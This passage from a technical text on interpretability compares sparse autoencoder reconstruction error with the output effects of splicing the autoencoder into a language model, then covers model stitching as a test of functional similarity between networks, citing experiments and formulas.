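The test that Ding and colleagues designed would work for surrogates with few changes. The reference would be the original layer, which every surrogate should match. One would train many surrogates for that layer, compute each one's similarity to the original activations, splice each into the network, and correlate the similarity scores with the KL divergence of the outputs instead of with a gap in accuracy. The set should include poor surrogates and several good ones, with a separate correlation for the good ones, because a few obvious failures could otherwise produce a high correlation by themselves.

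## Reconstruction error and the effect of splicing a surrogate into the network

Research on sparse autoencoders gives more direct evidence about surrogates, because papers on them usually report both the reconstruction error and the effect of splicing. The many pairs of results show how well the error predicts the effect.

### How to splice a sparse autoencoder

For a language model, the test has four steps:

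1. Run the original network on a text. Record the activation vector $x$ for every token at the chosen layer, and the probabilities $p$ that the network gives to each possible next token.
2. Pass each $x$ through the autoencoder to get its reconstruction $\hat x$.
3. Run the original network on the same text again, but overwrite $x$ with $\hat x$ at the chosen layer. This gives new probabilities $q$.
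4. Compare $q$ with $p$ and average over many tokens.

Most experiments overwrite the activations at every position in the text at once. An error at one token can then also change the predictions for later tokens, because attention moves information between positions.

Step 2 gives the reconstruction error. To make it comparable between layers, one divides it by the error of a trivial surrogate that always outputs the mean activation $\bar x$:

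$$\text{normalized error} = \frac{\sum_i\|x_i-\hat x_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|x_i-\bar x\|^2}$$

Variance explained is 1 minus this number. Some papers divide by the squared length of $x$ without subtracting the mean, and some report the ratio of lengths instead of squared lengths, so an error of 0.5 in those papers is 0.25 as a ratio of squared lengths.

A few extreme activations can dominate the denominator, just as they can dominate CKA. In the middle of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in much of this research, the activation at the first position of a text has a length of around 3,000, while two activations from ordinary text are only about 82 apart on average. In short texts, most of the variance therefore comes from the difference between the first token and all the others, and a surrogate could explain that variance while getting every other token's activation wrong.

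Step 4 measures the effect on the outputs in two ways, by the KL divergence between $p$ and $q$ and by the added loss. For a language model, the loss is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log(\text{probability of the actual next token})$. The two measures would be equal on average if the original's probabilities matched the true frequencies of the next token, but in general they can differ. Suppose the next word in a text is "blue", and the original gives 0.3 to "blue", 0.6 to "clear" and 0.1 to "gray". If the spliced network gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the added loss is zero, although the top prediction has changed and the KL divergence is 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). KL divergence is therefore the better measure of functional agreement, while added loss shows how much of the network's ability survives.

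### Loss recovered and its generous baseline

It is hard to tell whether an added loss of, say, 0.1 nats is large. Many papers therefore convert it to a percentage. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, define the loss recovered as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the original network's loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activations. A perfect surrogate scores 100%, and one that is no better than zeros scores 0%.

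The problem with this measure is its baseline, $H_0$, because zeroing the residual stream removes everything the network has computed about the text so far. GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3.1 nats on web text. If zeroing left it no better than a uniform guess among its 50,257 tokens, its loss would rise to 10.8 nats. A surrogate that adds 0.145 nats would then recover 98.1% of the loss, and one that adds 0.29 nats would still recover 96.2%.

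In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million directions on GPT-4 activations taken five-sixths of the way through the network. Splicing it in recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zeroing the activations, but training a language model to the same loss as the spliced one would take only 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. The compute figure gives a much better idea of how much the splice degrades GPT-4, although a smaller model with the same loss wouldn't necessarily make the same predictions.

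The baseline also depends on which activations are zeroed. Zeroing the output of a single MLP usually raises the loss far less than zeroing the residual stream, so the same added loss gives a lower percentage of loss recovered for an MLP surrogate. Loss recovered is therefore unreliable for comparing surrogates of different layers or networks, but within one layer of one network it ranks surrogates in the same order as added loss.

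### Why the size of an error does not determine its effect

Let $z(x)$ be the logits, the raw scores that the remaining layers compute from $x$ and that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The error $d = \hat x - x$ shifts the logits by $\delta = z(x+d) - z(x)$. Putting the softmax formula into the definition of KL divergence gives an exact expression:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \log\sum_y p_y e^{\delta_y} - \sum_y p_y\delta_y$$

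For small $\delta$, the first term is approximately the mean of the logit shifts plus half their variance, with each token weighted by its probability $p_y$. The second term subtracts the mean, so only the variance is left:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

If the error is small, $\delta$ is approximately $Jd$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each logit with respect to each activation. Hence

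$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac12\,d^\top J^\top F J\,d$$

Doubling an error quadruples its effect, but the effect also depends on the error's direction through $J^\top FJ$. An error has no effect if the remaining layers are insensitive to its direction, or if it raises all the logits equally. It has very little effect if it only shifts the logits of tokens that had almost no probability.

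One example is a network with two neurons and two possible outputs, in which the gap between the two logits is $0.1h_1 + h_2$. At an input where both outputs have probability 0.5, the formula reduces to the square of the change in the gap, divided by 8. An error of length 1 in $h_2$ changes the gap by 1 and gives a KL divergence of about 0.125 nats (the exact value is 0.120). An error of the same length in $h_1$ changes the gap by 0.1 and gives 0.00125 nats, a hundred times less. At an input where the network already gives one output a probability of 0.99, the same error in $h_2$ gives only about 0.005 nats.

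The same reasoning applies to averages. Suppose an autoencoder's errors on similar inputs have the second-moment matrix $S = \mathbb{E}[dd^\top]$. The mean squared error is the trace of $S$, and the mean KL divergence is about half the trace of $J^\top FJS$. The squared error weights all directions equally, while the KL divergence weights them by how sensitive the outputs are to each. One determines the other only if the outputs are equally sensitive to every direction, or if the surrogates being compared all distribute their errors across directions in the same way.

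A small enough error does guarantee a small change in output. Suppose there is a number $L$, called a Lipschitz constant, such that moving the activations by some distance never moves the logits by more than $L$ times that distance. Then a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \le \tfrac14 L^2\|d\|^2$$

This is true for errors of any size, as long as $L$ is valid throughout a region that contains both $x$ and $\hat x$. Networks made of linear maps and ReLUs have a single such constant for all inputs. Standard attention has one on any bounded region, but not for all inputs, because it multiplies activations by each other.

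In the two-neuron example, the bound is 0.126 nats for every error of length 1. That is nearly exact for the error in $h_2$ but a hundred times too high for the error in $h_1$, because $L$ describes the most sensitive direction. The bound is much looser for deep networks, because the smallest valid $L$ for many layers together is hard to calculate and people often multiply the constants of the individual layers instead. If each of 12 layers could at most double the length of an error, the product would be 4,096, and the bound for an error of length 1 would be about 4 million nats. There is no matching lower bound, since a large error can have no effect.

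### Are autoencoder errors worse than random ones?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether the errors of real autoencoders point in harmful directions. Gurnee spliced reconstructions into the residual stream of GPT-2 small and measured the KL divergence, then repeated the measurement with each activation replaced by a random point at the same distance from it as the reconstruction. The reconstructions produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times that of the random points, depending on the layer. Gurnee called the errors pathological because they suggested that autoencoders systematically miss something the network needs.

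The formula suggests a less worrying explanation. A random error spreads its squared length evenly over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream. If the outputs depended on only ten of those dimensions, and equally on each, only 1.3% of the error's squared length would affect them. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an autoencoder's errors probably do too, because each error is an activation minus its reconstruction.

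Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with baselines designed to remove this difference. They drew two random vectors from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, subtracted one from the other, and scaled the result to the length of the autoencoder's error. In a second version, they subtracted one real activation from another. Neither version uses the activation being tested. An earlier baseline had moved the tested activation toward another one, which partly subtracts the tested activation. They found that this subtraction changes the outputs more than a comparable step in an unrelated direction.

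Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that autoencoder errors do much more damage than evenly spread random errors, but most of the gap disappeared against the new baselines. At layer 6, the KL divergences nearly matched for autoencoders of various sparsities. The match was worse at some other layers, and they don't explain why it depends on the layer.

So autoencoder errors may not be unusually harmful. But the new baselines don't make reconstruction error look like a better predictor of output agreement, because errors of equal length still differed severalfold in effect depending on their direction.

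*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also suggests that copying the overall statistics of real activations is not enough to make synthetic ones behave like them. It found that GPT-2's outputs change more when one moves an activation toward another real activation than in a random direction. Real activations also sit on plateaus, regions where small changes barely affect the output. Synthetic activations built from an autoencoder's directions lacked these plateaus, even when they reproduced some statistical and geometric properties of real autoencoder codes.

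### Training on the outputs instead of the activations

If reconstruction error gives weight to the wrong directions, one can train the autoencoder on the outputs directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this for GPT-2 small. (Dan Braun, the first author, is not the Braun whose work on linear networks appeared earlier.) They trained three kinds of autoencoder, all with a penalty that keeps the number of active directions low:

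- The local version minimizes the squared reconstruction error at its own layer, as usual.
- The end-to-end version ignores reconstruction. During training, the researchers splice it into the frozen network and minimize the KL divergence between the original and spliced outputs.
- The downstream version also minimizes KL divergence, but adds the squared error at every later layer.

The extra term in the downstream version is

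$$\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\big\|\hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\big\|^2$$

where $L$ now stands for the number of layers, $l$ is the layer of the splice, $a^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ in the original run, $\hat a^{(k)}$ are those in the spliced run, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the term. The sum starts one layer after the splice, so this version has no direct incentive to reconstruct its own layer.

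For a detailed comparison, Braun and colleagues chose three autoencoders at layer 6 that added about the same loss:

| Version | Active directions per token | Added loss (nats) | Average length of reconstruction relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| Downstream | 36.8 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

Excluding the first token of each text, the end-to-end autoencoder's reconstructions are less than a third as long as the original activations. A vector that short must differ from the original by at least 69% of the original's length, so the squared error is at least 48% of the squared length. This surrogate still added no more loss than the local one, though it would look like a failure if judged by reconstruction error.

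The outputs stay close to the original network's partly because GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each layer uses it. When Braun and colleagues corrected for length, the end-to-end reconstructions improved greatly but were still worse than the local ones. Some of the remaining gap may come from sparsity, since the local autoencoder used more than twice as many active directions for the same added loss. With about 40 active directions each, the local version added 0.228 nats of loss and the end-to-end version added 0.099.

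With the end-to-end autoencoder spliced in, activations also stayed far from the original network's at every later layer, which suggests that the spliced network was reaching similar outputs through different computations. Two end-to-end autoencoders trained from different random seeds learned quite different directions, unlike two local ones. The downstream version largely fixed both problems. Its errors at later layers were close to the local version's, and its directions were similar from seed to seed, while it kept nearly all the improvement in added loss. The two versions that use the outputs take 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

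In layer 10, for example, the local autoencoder had a cluster of dictionary directions for information that the network made almost no use of. Activations there vary most along a direction that is almost exactly the one that marks the first token. At later positions, the local autoencoder reproduced small variations along this direction faithfully, whereas the downstream one barely did, with a correlation of 0.26 between input and output. Braun and colleagues tested whether these variations mattered by replacing the value along this direction with one from a different text at all positions after the first. The KL divergence from the original outputs was only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 directions they tested.

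Lee and Heimersheim later scaled up the errors of all three kinds of autoencoder. With the local version, the KL divergence rose much as it did for random vectors that matched the activations' covariance. With the other two, it stayed low until the error reached a length of about 50, then rose sharply. The quadratic formula cannot describe such a curve. An error may be harmless at its training size but do serious damage if it is somewhat larger.

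End-to-end training may also be unnecessary. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained autoencoders on squared error for most of the run and on a mixture of squared error and KL divergence for only the last 25 million tokens. This cut the added loss by 20 to 50%, about as much as end-to-end training from the start, except in the sparsest setting. A rank-2 adapter, which can change each of the autoencoder's weight matrices along only two directions, achieved more than half of the improvement. Several other small corrections gave similar gains, but combining them with the fine-tuning helped little. Karvonen concludes that the corrections and the fine-tuning all remove the same simple source of error. That would make sense if much of the damage came from errors in a few sensitive directions.

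The same paper contains a clean comparison between the two measurements. Karvonen fine-tuned one autoencoder on the mixture and another on KL divergence alone. The one trained on KL divergence alone had a much larger reconstruction error, but their losses on new text were practically identical, so ranking them by error would suggest a clear difference in performance that the outputs don't show.

### Do the two rankings agree?

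A researcher who has trained several surrogates needs to know which to keep. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that a bad ranking leads people to put effort into changes that only look like improvements and to overlook real ones.

The rankings agree best when the surrogates differ in only one respect. Gao and colleagues studied k-sparse autoencoders, which keep the $k$ largest entries of the code and set the rest to zero. When they held $k$ fixed and varied the dictionary size, both the KL divergence and the added loss followed a clean power law in the squared error, so a lower error reliably meant better agreement. This pattern broke when they changed $k$ after training, and it did not carry over to other kinds of autoencoder. Compared with older designs, k-sparse autoencoders improved more on downstream loss than on squared error, and they added less loss at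 the same squared error, so reconstruction alone would have understated their improvement.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) tests autoencoders that save storage by letting each dictionary direction use only a few of the layer's neurons. It compares three versions with an ordinary autoencoder at each of six layers drawn from four language models. Within every layer, the autoencoders with lower reconstruction error recovered more of the loss. Across all 24 autoencoders, however, the rank correlation between the two measures, calculated from the published averages, is only about 0.66. For example, a surrogate for Qwen2.5-3B with a relative error of 0.764 recovered 83% of the loss, while one for Llama-3.2-1B with a slightly lower error of 0.757 recovered 61%.

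Part of this mismatch must come from the denominators, because both the typical size of the activations and the damage from zeroing them vary between networks. The perfect agreement within layers is also partly due to the choice of surrogates, since the four at each layer differed widely in quality and shared the same training objective. Ranking several good surrogates is harder, for the same reason that similarity scores were so poor at distinguishing networks trained from different seeds.

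Reconstruction error can also be too insensitive to rank surrogates. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) released autoencoders for the Qwen3 language models and reported both variance explained and added loss. On average over the layers of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, doubling the number of active directions from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained but generally reduced the added loss. The two measures also varied differently with depth. Variance explained was substantial at nearly every layer, while added loss was low for the first two layers, much higher for the next few and then gradually lower again.

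Agreement on outputs also doesn't show which surrogate is best for interpretation. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven types on eight measures, including loss recovered and tests of whether individual directions correspond to single concepts. With fewer than 100 active directions, a variant of the k-sparse design recovered the most loss. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn concepts at several levels of generality together, came fifth, but they did best on five of the eight measures, mainly those that test how well an autoencoder detects concepts and keeps them apart. Larger dictionaries recovered more loss, but in most types they separated concepts less well. In Karvonen's fine-tuning experiments, autoencoders trained end to end scored lower on several of these measures than other autoencoders with similar added loss. Karvonen cautions that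 the network's own representations may be more entangled than the representations that score well on these tests.

Deshpande (2026) proves in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that two reconstructions with the same squared error and sparsity can preserve different information. The proof needs only two neurons and two inputs, each of which activates a different neuron with strength 1. One surrogate reconstructs the first neuron's activation as 1.5 instead of 1, and another makes the same error on the second neuron. Their errors are equal, but a readout that uses only the first neuron gives the right answer with the second surrogate and a wrong one with the first.

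Deshpande turned this freedom into a training objective. For a matrix $X$ with one row of activations per token, the matrix

$$K_X = X(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$$

converts any list of target values, one per token, into the predictions of the best linear readout of $X$. Here $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large readout weights. A decoder-preserving autoencoder minimizes the usual squared error plus a term for the difference between $K_X$ and $K_{\hat X}$. The squared error has to stay because the second term is zero whenever $X$ and $\hat X$ have the same Gram matrix. Like CKA, it ignores rotations, which a frozen readout does not.

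Deshpande trained three pairs of autoencoders on GPT-2 small, one in each pair with the new term and one without. Within each pair, the reconstruction errors differed by at most about 0.3%. The new term reduced the disagreement between refitted readouts by 10.6 to 11.4%. With the network's own frozen readout, the KL divergence on ordinary web text fell by only 1.0 to 2.6%.

Deshpande also tried a specific task, in which the network must continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The decoder-preserving autoencoders did worse in all three pairs, by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points of accuracy, although they were the better surrogates on average text and reconstruction error was practically equal. The experiment covers only one layer of one small model, but it shows that even when output agreement is measured directly, the ranking of surrogates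 can change with the kind of text.

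## Model stitching as a test of functional similarity

A sparse autoencoder's reconstructions are already in the original network's coordinates, so one can splice them in unchanged. But the neurons of a surrogate with its own weights, such as a distilled student, need not correspond to the original's. The original's later layers could therefore produce nonsense from the surrogate's activations, even if they contained all the right information. Model stitching addresses this mismatch by training a small map between the two networks.

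### How to stitch two networks

Take two trained networks, $f$ and $g$, that accept the same inputs.

1. Cut both networks at a chosen layer. Keep the early layers of $f$ (the sender) and the later layers of $g$ (the receiver).
2. Freeze the weights of both halves.
3. Insert a map $T$ between them, which gives the stitched network $h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big)$.
4. Train $T$ and nothing else.
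5. Run $h$ on new inputs and compare its performance with that of $g$.

The map $T$ is usually affine, meaning that it multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. In a convolutional image network, a layer's activations form a grid with several numbers, called channels, at each position. For these networks, $T$ is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map to the channels at every position, so it can mix channels but cannot move information between positions.

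Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, joined halves of image classifiers without the map. The classifiers had the same architecture but different random starting weights. The cross-entropy between the receiving network's outputs and the joined network's averaged 4.69 for one architecture and 6.99 for another, compared with 2.30 for giving all ten classes equal probability.

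Researchers train the map on one of three targets (CE stands for cross-entropy):

| Training target | What $T$ minimizes |
|---|---|
| The correct labels $y$ (task loss) | $\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{CE}(h(x),\,y)]$ |
| The receiving network's outputs | $\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{CE}(h(x),\,g(x))]$ |
| The receiving network's activations (direct matching) | $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert T(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x)\rVert^2$ |

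Training on the receiving network's outputs comes closest to functional agreement, because it rewards the map for reproducing $g$'s mistakes as well as its correct answers. Csiszárik and colleagues trained on labels and on outputs, found that the results were very highly correlated, and called both methods "task loss matching". *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* later found that the two can behave differently.

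Direct matching uses least-squares regression to predict the receiver's activations $B$ from the sender's activations $A$. The solution is $T = A^{+}B$, where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$, and computing it requires neither labels nor the receiver's later layers. However, regression shrinks features that it predicts poorly. If the sender's activations predict a feature with a correlation of 0.6, the predicted feature has 0.6 times the standard deviation of the real one, and a neuron that needs a strong signal may never activate. A map trained on task loss can amplify the feature instead.

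### Early results and the contrast with CKA

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers and called the resulting hybrids "Franken-CNNs". They wanted to know whether networks that learn different weights from the same data really differ or only appear to. They also pointed out that the existence of a map between two networks proves little unless the map is simple. If one can recover the input from the sender's activations, a perfect map always exists, since it can reconstruct the input and run the receiving network's early layers on it.

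Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned stitching into a measure of similarity by defining a stitching penalty, which is the error of the best stitched network minus the error of the unmodified receiver. For pairs of networks that differed only in their random seeds, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at every layer, whereas CKA varied between architectures and was sometimes as low as 0. When they compared a network that had learned its features without labels with one trained on labels, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the penalty never exceeded 3 points.

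Their explanation is that CKA counts every feature, while stitching counts only those the receiver can use. An irrelevant feature, such as surrogate B's extra neuron, therefore lowers CKA but doesn't harm a stitched network. Stitching can also show which of two representations is more useful, because the penalty can be negative. For example, stitching in early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000.

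Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as the sender to check whether the map alone could produce a low penalty. The penalty was high, especially at later layers. When they retrained all the receiver's layers instead of a small map, the test could no longer distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one.

Csiszárik and colleagues also found that successful stitches could have quite different CKA values. With maps trained on outputs, stitched ResNet-20 networks came close to full accuracy at nearly every layer. The worst stitch, after the first convolutional layer, kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers but failed badly at several.

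Bansal and colleagues took results like these as evidence that successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. If that were right, a surrogate that stitches well into the original would probably represent the same things.

### Stitching networks that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this inference on networks they had trained to use different cues. They put handwritten digits on colored backgrounds, with a different color for each digit, so a network could classify the images by either shape or color. The receiver learned from images with random background colors, so it could rely only on shape. The senders learned from several versions of the data. All accuracies below are for images in which color and digit match, with the stitch placed before the first block of layers.

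| What the sender learned from | Sender alone | Sender stitched into the shape network |
|---|---|---|
| Matching digits and colors | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Digits on random colors | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Colors, with random digits on top | 100% | 99.9% |
| Colors, with no digits at all | 68.6% | 99.9% |

The shape network alone scored 97.8%, so by the usual standard every sender was fully compatible with it, including one whose training data contained no digits.

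The test images contained digits, so some information about shape could still have passed through the color networks. Smith and colleagues therefore trained and tested the map on plain colored images, with a receiver that had only ever seen gray digits. The map had to turn red into something the receiver would classify as a 0, green into a 1, and so on. The stitched network was right 100% of the time at every layer, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on gray digits.

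They then removed the sender. For each class, they drew one random vector of the right size and made 6,000 noisy copies of it. These clusters of noise also stitched successfully into the shape network.

The same thing happened with larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of the other networks in these experiments was trained on Stylized ImageNet, where texture no longer indicates the class and a network has to use shape. Another was trained to recognize ten bird species from images of the sound frequencies in their songs. For that experiment, the map had to match ten classes of photographs with the ten species.

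| Sender and receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the final layer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet into birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

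The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the third row, where it is the Stylized network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Exceeding this baseline means little for the noise, because well-separated clusters are much easier to classify than photographs. The result still shows that a network trained on photographs can sort random vectors into the right classes after an affine map transforms them, even though the vectors contain no information about photographs.

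### Why separate clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues think that stitching succeeds largely because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, one per class. A little linear algebra shows why this would be enough. Suppose the activations for each class $c$ lie close to a center $\mu_c$, and the centers are linearly independent. For each class, pick any activation vector $v_c$ that the receiver assigns to class $c$. Then some matrix $T$ satisfies

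$$T\mu_c = v_c \quad \text{for every class } c$$

If the clusters are tight, $T$ maps each activation close to the correct $v_c$, and the receiver gives the correct answer. This holds whether the clusters came from color, birdsong or a random number generator.

A 1×1 convolution has less freedom than an arbitrary matrix because it must apply the same weights at every spatial position. The argument therefore applies most directly just before the final classifier, where no spatial positions remain and each class usually forms a tight cluster. This is consistent with the ImageNet results, which improve with depth.

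Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself but shifted all the labels by one, so the map had to make the receiver classify every 7 as an 8. A map that only matched equivalent information could not do this, but the stitching map did at the later layers. In the other, they spread out the clusters of noise. Accuracy fell, as expected, from 99.7% to 96.0% when the radius doubled from 0.5 to 1, though the clusters were still mostly separable.

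Bansal and colleagues had relied on untrained senders failing, but Smith and colleagues found several settings in which they succeeded. The explanation also accounts for this result. Plain colors, for example, remain separate after passing through layers with random weights.

### Task loss, direct matching and unfamiliar activations

Stitching can mislead about which layers are alike, even when both networks use the same information. Balogh and Jelasity (2024, *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*) trained ten small convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 photographs. They repeated the test in which a score must identify the corresponding layer in another copy of the network, and added an easier one in which each layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer of the same network.

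| Score | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Different copies, ResNet | Different copies, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Stitching, map trained on task loss | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitching, map from direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Distance left after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |

Between copies of the transformer, task-loss stitching identifies corresponding layers only slightly more often than random guessing, which would be right for about 8% of the 12 layers. Within a single network, it often rates a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer is to itself. Near-ties may explain part of this failure, since tiny differences in accuracy determine the best match when many layers stitch almost perfectly. But near-ties between distant layers are also a problem, because early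 and late layers have different functions.

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the trained map produced activations unlike any that the receiver normally gets. To test this, they trained a detector for each layer to distinguish activations caused by CIFAR-10 photographs from those caused by unrelated images, then applied the detectors to the stitched activations. With maps trained on task loss, the detectors could usually separate stitched activations from normal ones, often perfectly. This sometimes happened even when a layer was stitched to itself and training started from the identity map, which would have left the network unchanged. With direct matching, the activations looked normal whenever the stitched network was accurate.

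High accuracy from task-loss stitching may therefore depend on how the receiver responds to activations unlike those it normally receives, and that response is weak evidence of how either network ordinarily behaves.

They also ran the kind of test that Ding and colleagues designed, correlating each score with differences in probe accuracy. Across two architectures, three datasets and two versions of the test, the rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.98 for direct matching (scored by the stitched network's accuracy), between 0.63 and 0.99 for CKA, and between about 0 and 0.99 for Procrustes distance. The high correlations came from comparing different layers and heavily compressed copies of layers, which differ far more than several good surrogates would.

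Balogh and Jelasity argue that a failed stitch under task-loss matching can still provide evidence that two representations are *not* functionally similar, which makes sense given how easily the method succeeds. Smith and colleagues object that training may have missed a good map. Csiszárik and colleagues found that the starting point matters, and they got the most stable results by starting from the least-squares solution. A failure is more convincing if it persists from that start and from several others.

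### Testing what the sender ignores

Smith and colleagues' color networks give nearly the same activations for a red 3 and a red 8, while their shape networks don't. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) builds a test on this difference in invariance.

For each training image, the method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the sender's activations at the stitch are almost the same as for the real image. The result may look nothing like the photograph. The map then trains on these artificial images, with the unmodified receiving network's response to the same images as its target. If the receiving network is insensitive to the same differences as the sender, it responds to each artificial image much as it would to the real one, and the trained map also works on real photographs. If not, the targets bear little relation to the activations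 that the map receives, and the stitched network does badly on real photographs. Training on correct labels would defeat the purpose, because the receiving network's responses would play no part.

The paper also replaces accuracy with a direct comparison of outputs. If $g$ and $h$ are the class probabilities from the unmodified receiving network and the stitched one, their agreement on an input is

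$$\frac{g\cdot h}{\max(g\cdot g,\; h\cdot h)}$$

This measure equals 1 only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the networks give probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), it is 0.58/0.82, or about 0.71, even though both choose the same class.

In one experiment, the sender had learned to classify CIFAR-10 photographs by a colored pixel that indicated the class, while the receiver had learned from ordinary photographs. Standard stitching gave high agreement at the deep layers for every training target, including direct matching. With the artificial images, agreement fell to chance, except when the map was trained on labels. The new method also reduced the map's use of pixel cues that neither network had seen in training.

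The paper also computes CKA on the artificial images, and this variant can deviate from stitching scores. For both CKA and stitching, the artificial images revealed differences that the standard version had missed. The comparison is qualitative and covers only image classifiers, so it doesn't establish which score better predicts agreement between complete networks.

The new test may be too strict for surrogates. Agreement fell faster with depth even for two networks that differed only in their random seeds, because ordinary training leaves each network with blind spots of its own. Two networks could agree on every natural photograph and still respond differently to noise images designed around one network's blind spots. This difference matters for explaining how the original works, but less for predicting its outputs on ordinary inputs.

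### Stitching a surrogate into the original

Suppose someone distills a student from an original network, then trains an affine map to connect the student's first six layers to the original's later layers. If the stitched network is as accurate as the original, the student's layer-six activations contain enough information for a trained map to drive the original's later layers to correct answers. (For the reason surrogate A illustrates, one would also need to stitch in the other direction.) This accuracy does not show that the student uses the same features as the original, or that the student's own answers match the original's.

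The stitched network leaves out the surrogate's later layers, so a surrogate can stitch well and still disagree with the original. For example, the networks that add and subtract $h_1$ and $h_2$ would stitch perfectly. In a more realistic example, the color and shape networks stitch together with 99.9% accuracy when color and digit match, but they would give the same answer only about one time in ten on images with random combinations of color and digit.

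Stitched accuracy also doesn't measure how closely the stitched network agrees with the original. The shape network's accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.9% with a color network's early layers, so the stitched network disagreed with the original on at least 2.1% of the images. Training the map on the original's outputs and reporting the KL divergence from the original would measure this agreement. The surrogate's agreement with the original when both run unmodified would still need a separate test.

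A stitching result also means little unless the report of it states the map's capacity. An affine map between two layers of 768 neurons has 590,592 trainable numbers, while a 1×1 convolution between 64 channels and 64 others has 4,160. Even the smaller kind can do more than align representations, because the shape network's accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5% when Smith and colleagues stitched it to itself. Two controls would help to show how much the map contributes:

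- Stitch the original to itself with the same kind of map and the same training. Any gain in accuracy comes from the map.
- Stitch an untrained network into the original. If it does nearly as well as the surrogate, the result says little about what the surrogate has learned.

A swap without a map is stricter because nothing can adapt to the surrogate's errors. Surrogate C, for example, passes only with a trained map. The stricter test suits a surrogate meant to replace one of the original's layers. It is unreasonable for a separately trained student, which would fail even if it differed from the original only in the order of its neurons. Bansal and colleagues note that one can choose the family of maps to match the differences one wants to ignore. If the map may only reorder neurons, for example, the test ignores only differences in neuron order.

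A sparse autoencoder already contains a map of this kind, since its decoder is an affine map from the sparse code to the original's activations. Ordinary training on squared error resembles direct matching, and end-to-end training resembles training a stitching map on the receiving network's outputs. End-to-end autoencoders and the task-loss maps that Balogh and Jelasity studied also both lead to unusual activations. For autoencoders, matching activations at later layers largely fixed this. The 2025 paper on invariance-aware stitching proposes training maps in a similar way, by matching activations from the stitch up to the layer before the output.

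### Bridges between dense and sparse transformers

In OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues also train maps, called bridges, between a surrogate and an original. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense network's activations into the sparse network's, and a linear decoder that translates them back. The encoder is a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the values largest in magnitude and sets the rest to zero.

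In stitching terms, the training loss combines direct matching in both directions with matching of outputs. The output terms come from the hybrid runs:

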